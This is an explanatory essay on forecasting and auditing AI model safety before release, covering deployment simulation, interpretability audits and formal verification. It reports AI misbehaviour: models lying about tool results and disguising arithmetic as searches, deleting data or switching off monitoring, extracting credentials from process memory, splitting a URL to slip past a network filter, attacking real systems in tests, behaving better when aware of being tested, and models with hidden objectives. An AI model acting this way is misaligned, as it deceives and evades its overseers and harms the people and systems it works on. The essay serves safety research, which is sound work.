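A lab that has already released a model has millions of real conversations to replay, which are better than invented scenes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how well this kind of deployment simulation forecasts a new model's behaviour.

### From old conversations to a forecast

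The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
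5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Few safety tests include anything like the final check. A forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 can later be compared with ordinary use and found wrong, but a finding that a model cheats in a third of the scenes designed to tempt it can't be checked this way, because it isn't a prediction about ordinary use.

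Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

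The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered its forecasts in March 2026 and revised them in April, after making the simulation more realistic. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results that would test the forecasts.

### How good were the forecasts?

Before a release, a lab most needs to know whether some problem is about to get much worse. To judge this, OpenAI usually relies on hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with a simulation that replays past use. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

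Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times. Both results are little better than chance, though wrong predictions matter less when the rate has barely changed.

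The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
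|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is the kind of warning a lab wants. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

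Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed, which favours an assumption of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defence, since assuming no change can never give a lab warning of an increase. However, a lab does not know before release which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

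When OpenAI released the model, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included early forecasts. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The researchers later measured 63. OpenAI said that it used the forecasts mainly to check for large deteriorations, and the results support that use better than any use that requires more precision.

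### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI called calculator hacking. A bug in training had rewarded the model for superficial use of the browser. This behavior accounted for most of the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 after release.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search for new faults found this one, though it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it in advance. Ordinary requests were enough to bring out a fault that the older model did not have. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because it was the only new fault in the period and a fairly common one. They also ran the search in hindsight, so it is not yet clear how often such a search finds faults that nobody knows about.

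The same fault produced the worst forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A lab that believed the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved when the rate had tripled. Disguising a sum as a search does little harm, but the same error in a forecast of help with violent crime would be serious.

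### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from real use, or because people start to have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations using GPT-5.4. Since these conversations came from the same model's real use, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. They compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changed conversations.

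The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, and they say they have since dealt with this. That is encouraging, because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict people's habits. The next set of forecasts should show whether the researchers identified the right cause.

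Changes in the conversations mattered less, but this was an easy case because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months in the same product, and most people presumably kept using it for the same things. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result after a sudden jump in a model's abilities. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but the finding suggests that a lab should replay its most recent conversations.

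### Replaying work that involves tools

Replaying a chat is relatively simple, because the model needs little besides the text. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or contact other computers. The lab can't restore all of those files, programs and computers to the state they were in during the original task. It also can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems, since the model might do the damage that the lab is trying to forecast.

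Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the results of tool calls. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model the real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

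That experiment used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring systems, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That difference is too large to be chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

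The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor would have caught every case.

### Can the model tell?

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation it was shown was a test or real use. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test they tried. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

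The model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the rates differ because tool errors and other surprises tend to prompt such thoughts. If so, the simulation may have included slightly fewer surprises than real use.

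These figures are much better than those for traditional tests, but they don't prove that a model can't recognise a replay. GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation looked like a test, and replays can pass that check more easily than a direct comparison with real use. The earlier replies in a replay were also written by a different model, which isn't usually the case in ordinary conversations, and a capable model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

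Astra's replays did less well on the side-by-side comparison of coding sessions, which is a stricter check. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. That makes the comparison between Astra and Sol more credible, although it can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

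### A version for outsiders

Private conversations are the best material for a replay, but only the labs have them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had agreed to have their conversations published.

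With about 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast for three recent models was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Replaying the old chats even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. But the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time, and they were much less reliable for faults involving tools and long tasks. Few people used chatbots for such work in 2023. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

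Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial scenes to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked those models in nearly the same order.

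Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. Everyday chats may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case a good score is weaker evidence about grave misbehaviour than it seems. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### What a replay leaves out

In these experiments, the simulation could not be expected to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias this introduces. That would help only if the old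 conversations included the kind of situation that leads to the failure.

The researchers simulated only one reply at a time. Such a replay can't show how a user would respond to a bad answer, or whether repeated pressure over the next 20 messages would make the model misbehave. Early experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limitation may matter little for average rates. It probably matters more for deliberate attacks, because an attacker adapts to each reply and the attacks in old conversations were aimed at the old model.

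The sample also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, programmers who connect to the models directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. This left out some of the people a lab might worry about, since someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer a temporary chat.

The same grader measures misbehaviour before and after release, so a forecast may match the later measurement even though both omit any deception the grader fails to detect. For several categories, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

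Tests of unusual situations therefore remain necessary, as OpenAI says. Astra's system card reports that replaying ordinary coding work produced few severe flags. It also reports that AISI put the same model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source software unrelated to its task. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so the rate in real use could be lower. But a random sample of ordinary office work might never have included such a situation.

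### Systems with no close predecessor

Deployment simulation still relies on evidence from field use, but of an earlier model, much as the FAA, in Downer's account, relies on the record of earlier airliners. It improves on the FAA's approach in one respect, because the lab can observe how the new model behaves in the old conditions instead of assuming it will behave like its predecessor. The lab still has to assume the conditions will stay much the same.

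Past use is least reliable as a guide to future use when a system can do something new. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Replaying ordinary chats would probably have missed these failures too, because a replayed chat ends after one reply, and the model had more chances to do something unwanted the longer it worked.

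For a system like this, a lab can still replay old tasks to check that familiar work has not become more dangerous. It can give extra weight to the longest and hardest tasks, since those are probably closest to what people will ask of the new system. Beyond that, it has to write the tasks itself, which brings back the problems of artificial tests. If no earlier model had the ability being tested, the lab can get real conversations to replay only by letting someone use the system.

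## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

Artificial tests and replays measure what a model writes and does. A model with a harmful aim could pass all of them by behaving well until its release. But the aim would have to affect the model's choices at some point, so interpretability researchers look for traces it might leave in the model's internal calculations, even while the model's answers look harmless.

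Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues more broadly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a lab can discover a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, only by trying messages on the model. If researchers could see how the model works, they might be able to block every jailbreak systematically. The lab would then depend less on having tried the right message, just as the programmer who read her calendar function knew which dates to check.

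### The main tools

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A lab can record all of them exactly, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest tool is a probe, which detects one property. To build a probe for lying, researchers might record activations from a thousand honest statements and a thousand lies, then find weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b high when the activation h comes from a lie and low when it doesn't. Calculating this sum for new text takes almost no computation. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. But a probe can detect only a property that researchers thought to look for, and it may learn the wrong one. For example, if most of the lies in the sample came from novels, the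 probe might detect fiction instead of lying.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature and each a is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts in which it is strongest, so its label is an interpretation. The sum only approximates the original activation and may leave something out.

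A feature can be active without affecting what the model does. To test whether it has an effect, researchers use steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature in the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. Suppressing a single feature related to refusal raised it back to 93%.

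This suggests that the model still had the information it needed and that the feature helped keep it from answering correctly. A lab worried about sandbagging would like to do the same for dangerous abilities. But Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and they set up the behaviour themselves and knew every right answer.

The newest of these tools translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works:

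1. Researchers make three copies of a model and leave the first unchanged as the object of study.
2. The second copy receives an activation from the first and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
4. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) acknowledges that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It rewards descriptions that help the third copy, which can still contain invented details. In one case the tool reported a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Anthropic can catch such errors by checking the text,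 but it has no equally simple check for a false statement about the model's reasoning. It therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Translation also takes a lot of compute, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating one activation per token of a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. A lab can run probes on everything, but it has to choose what to translate.

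### Searching for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim so they could test whether auditors would detect it. They taught it about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and this extended to behaviour that its training had never rewarded.

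Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included studying features, provoking the model and searching the training data.

The result is encouraging and suggests that outside auditors need more access than a chat window provides. But it is weak evidence about how often audits succeed. All three teams examined the same model, so their successes were not independent trials. Even if they had been, three successes would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a method that misses 63% of hidden aims.

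The result is also weak evidence of what auditors can learn from a model's internals alone. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. An aim that arose by itself might come from a few examples among billions, or from no particular examples at all. Anthropic therefore ran the game again with AI auditors that had no access to the training data behind the aim. They found the aim 12% to 15% of the time with the translation tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

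That is a large improvement, but the best auditors still missed the aim about six times in seven. The aim was also fairly conspicuous, since it produced dozens of strange habits. A model whose aim included avoiding detection might not show such habits. An aim that arose by itself might also be vaguer than a planted one, or take effect only in rare situations, and researchers would have no known answer to check their findings against. Some of these aims may be easier to find than planted ones, but researchers cannot learn how many by auditing planted aims.

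### What Anthropic has found before releases

Anthropic has examined the internals of several models before release, and the clearest result concerns test awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The interpretability team identified a pattern in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%.

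Nanda and his colleagues conclude that the tests had been measuring test awareness rather than alignment. That slightly overstates the finding, because the model still behaved acceptably in about 92% of cases when the pattern was weaker, but the perfect score was clearly misleading. The true rate of misbehaviour without any test awareness could be higher than 8%, since the method removed only part of that awareness. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations may disrupt its judgement in other ways. A lab can check for such disruption by subtracting random patterns of the same size and seeing whether behaviour gets worse by as much.

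Anthropic also used translation on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found signs of suspicion that the models had not expressed. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail him. In some runs where the model declined and wrote nothing about a test, the translated text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of destructive actions during programming, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned any suspicion. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and less than 1% for real conversations.

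These figures don't show that suspicion changed what the model did. For that, a lab needs steering, as with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes monitoring on a larger scale. The company periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually strong. The threshold was the 99th percentile of a reference set, so each feature would flag about one in 100 ordinary transcripts. Another model then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as stories about a deceptive character, and people read the most worrying of those that remained.

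In one case, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to submit a signed change to some code. The model lacked the necessary credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features related to security risks were active while it did so, and the translated text described the attempt as risky. Neither tool gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong, and researchers could not tell why it went ahead despite registering the danger.

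Surprisingly, steering the model by strengthening features for forbidden actions made those actions more likely in some situations and less likely in others, apparently because the model sometimes became more cautious when the wrongdoing was more prominent. Detecting such a feature therefore isn't enough to show whether the model is about to break a rule or refuse to. A lab also can't make a model safe simply by deleting its concept of wrongdoing.

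By June 2026, Anthropic was running probes on every transcript during most of the later training of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes an automated audit in which the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. The translated text described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". A careful reader could have inferred the trick from the command itself, but the translation makes an innocent explanation less plausible.

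Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that these probes revealed, but it never used their scores directly as a reward or penalty. Punishing a model whenever a probe detected deception might only teach it to deceive in ways the probe can't detect, just as punishing suspicious thoughts in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them.

Using the most thorough internal monitoring it had described, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while internally representing them as forbidden. A month later, the same model attacked real people and organisations during AISI's test. Anthropic had identified the tendency, but examining individual transcripts could not show how often it would appear in a new situation or how much harm it would do.

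The audits of Mythos 5.2 left a similar gap. They linked test awareness to many of the model's choices but, as cheema complained, gave little idea of what the model would have done without that awareness. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help to find out.

### How reliable could interpretability become?

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural tests. Its tools make errors, and networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. He therefore rejects an argument he once accepted, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards because a clever AI could fake good behaviour perfectly but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. He agrees that behavioural tests are weak, but thinks this argument holds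 them to a stricter standard than interpretability.

It is especially hard to show that a model is not deceptive. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have looked in the wrong place, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they tried to explain. The suggestion is sound in principle, but nobody was close to understanding a model that well.

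Nanda still wants labs to use interpretability as one layer among several. A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first, and a probe may detect something that a reader of the model's written reasoning would miss. His pessimism is limited to human research on systems far more intelligent than people. He thinks AIs doing research might make unexpected breakthroughs, and that imperfect methods could make earlier systems much safer.

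Some respondents qualify his view in opposite directions. One points out that companies work hard to make commercial models sound friendly, so a commercial model's words may reveal less than a research model's, and its internals may be relatively more informative. Another doubts that evidence from internals alone would persuade other people that a model is deceptive. That would make it harder for a lab to justify delaying a profitable release.

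In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as one of the cases that had influenced him. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

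Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that complete explanations have proved difficult. Another is that the work is urgent, because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators need to know why models have attacked real systems. Anthropic now uses translation tools as the basis for monitors it runs on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

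Both teams had strong reasons to want a complete explanation of a frontier model, so their decisions are good evidence that one is not close, though they don't show that it is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early. Much of the evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together came from an old image model, and he finds that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also says researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

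Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls his essay a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether its techniques apply to the labs' models, whose designs are secret. Even if they do apply, understanding most neurons one at a time would not rule out a harmful aim that depended on many of them together. But it would give researchers, including those who hope to prove something about a model's behaviour, a much better place to start.

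### What is it worth to find nothing?

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim. Its auditors examine the model's internals and find nothing. If they never raise false alarms, the odds that the model has such an aim are now the old odds multiplied by the miss rate, which is the share of such aims that the audit fails to detect.

| Share of hidden aims that the audit finds | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
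|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If an audit succeeds only as often as Anthropic's AI auditors did without training data, a clean result would hardly change the lab's opinion. Ten clean audits would reduce the chance of a hidden aim to about 2% if they were independent, but auditors using the same tool will tend to miss the same aims. The tools also keep changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. It detects intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version, so some earlier searches that found nothing may have missed what was there.

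Nobody knows which row of the table applies to aims that arise by themselves, because researchers can't count the ones they miss. They can measure the miss rate for planted aims, but this takes a lot of work. By the rule of three, a lab that wanted to show a miss rate below 1% would need auditors to find about 300 different planted aims without missing any.

A lab could still learn a useful amount from a smaller trial. It could plant various aims in copies of the model it intends to release, mix them with unaltered copies, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. This would measure how often the auditors miss planted aims and how often they raise false alarms on that model. If they missed most of the planted aims, the lab should give almost no weight to a clean result from them on the model itself. If they found nearly all of them, it could give that result more weight,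 but only for aims that resemble the planted ones.

Finding signs of a hidden aim is more informative than finding none. If auditors find such signs and steering confirms that the aim affects the model's choices, the lab has a strong reason to delay release, even if the model has passed every behavioural test.

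## Can safety be proved?

A test or an audit can miss a fault, and a lab seldom knows how often that happens. A mathematical proof shows that a property holds for every input it covers, including those nobody thought to try. The programmer with the calendar function could check all 146,097 dates in a cycle, but most programs accept far too many inputs for that. A proof can cover them all at once, just as a line of algebra shows that the sum of any two odd numbers is even.

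Formal verification applies this reasoning to software and other engineered systems. Engineers need an exact mathematical description of the system, a specification of what the system must or must not do, and assumptions about whatever the description leaves out, such as the computer's chips. They look for a proof that the described system meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Even with a flawless proof, the system can fail if the description doesn't match what the engineers built, if the specification omits something they wanted, or if an assumption is false.

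### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the computer can do. In 2009 its developers proved that its code, about 8,700 lines in the language C, always does what its specification requires. Among other things, this means that the kernel never crashes. The seL4 website reports that the developers later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor actually runs, and showed that the specification implies strong security properties.

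*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Red-teaming is valuable here because a red team can attack the assumptions behind a proof as well as the code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof assumes the hardware works as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and some low-level code that manages the processor's memory caches is correct. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. Even a verified kernel doesn't make the whole system secure if engineers design or start up the rest of it badly.

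*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three programs that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return incorrect results. They were in the specifications, auxiliary tools, and the "shim" layer that connects verified code to everything else. In an email discussion of the study, Faria (2017) pointed out the more reassuring finding that the researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of searching.

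The proofs had therefore worked as intended, but a crash does just as much damage when its cause lies outside the proof. Anyone relying on a verified system has to use ordinary tests and reviews to check what the proof doesn't cover.

### Bounding a neural network

A lab can easily get an exact description of a neural network, since it has every weight. But there are so many weights that reasoning about them is difficult.

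Suppose that the inputs x and y can each be any number from 0 to 1. The network has two units of a common type called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, y − x)

The output is a + b, and an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs without finding a violation would not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs.

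A quick method is to work out a range for each step. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that a and b can't both equal 1 at once.

To get a better answer, she can split the problem into cases:

1. If x is at least as large as y, then b is zero and the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
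2. If x is smaller than y, then a is zero and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

The output never exceeds 1, so she has proved the property for every possible input. But each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them may have up to 2^n cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks.

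*Reluplex* (2017) presents a method that avoids many of the splits. The method starts from a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method allows temporary mismatches between a unit's input and output, fixes them as it goes, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. *Reluplex* used the method to verify safety properties of networks built for a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One such property might be that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. The method could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

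ACAS Xu suits this approach because its inputs are a few measurements, such as distances and speeds, and its output is one of a few pieces of advice. Engineers can write down what counts as bad advice in a given region of the sky. Progress towards larger and less tidy networks has been slower than the growth of AI models. *Conv-Reluplex* adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but still cites the ACAS Xu result as a sign of the technique's potential for real-world use.

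In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. This second claim is too strong for a case like the small network above, where the gap between 1 and 1.5 leaves plenty of room for rounding errors. But an engineer would have to prove that the errors stay small, and they can accumulate over billions of calculations.

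Faster tools would not be enough to prove a chatbot safe. The requirement "never helps anyone make a nerve agent" is not an inequality about the network's outputs, because whether a piece of text helps depends on what it means and who reads it.

### Checking the output instead of the network

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to establish safety despite the size of the network. A lab would prevent a powerful AI system from acting directly on the world. The system would propose an action, such as a plan for running a power grid, and a separate mechanism would allow it only after establishing that it was safe. The lab wouldn't need to understand how the system had arrived at its proposal.

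The mechanism has three parts, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of an output | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A complete description of everything people want |
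| Verifier | Establishes whether the output meets the specification | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee need not be absolute. A verifier might prove that the probability of a blackout is below one in a million, according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an error in that model would weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

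(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps, but only 37% for 10,000. The lab can't derive ε from a proof and has to estimate it from observations of the world, but future conditions may differ from those observed.

For this reason the proposal includes monitoring during use. If measurements differ from the world model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a supporter, describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. That is much easier than proving that a plan will work for a year, but it assumes that the backup can recover from any state the verifier allows.

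### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the code, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Since roughly half of all missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

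Dickson expects the most serious threats from AI to be the hardest to model, because they involve people. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he says, a computer would have to simulate the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A developer also can't know whose minds to model, because a user may post a chatbot's answer anywhere.

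Dalrymple and colleagues recognise much of this. In their example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they note that whether advice does harm may depend on many facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, which interpretability researchers don't yet have. A substitute that is easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden words, may work until a capable system starts looking for plans that comply with it but still do harm.

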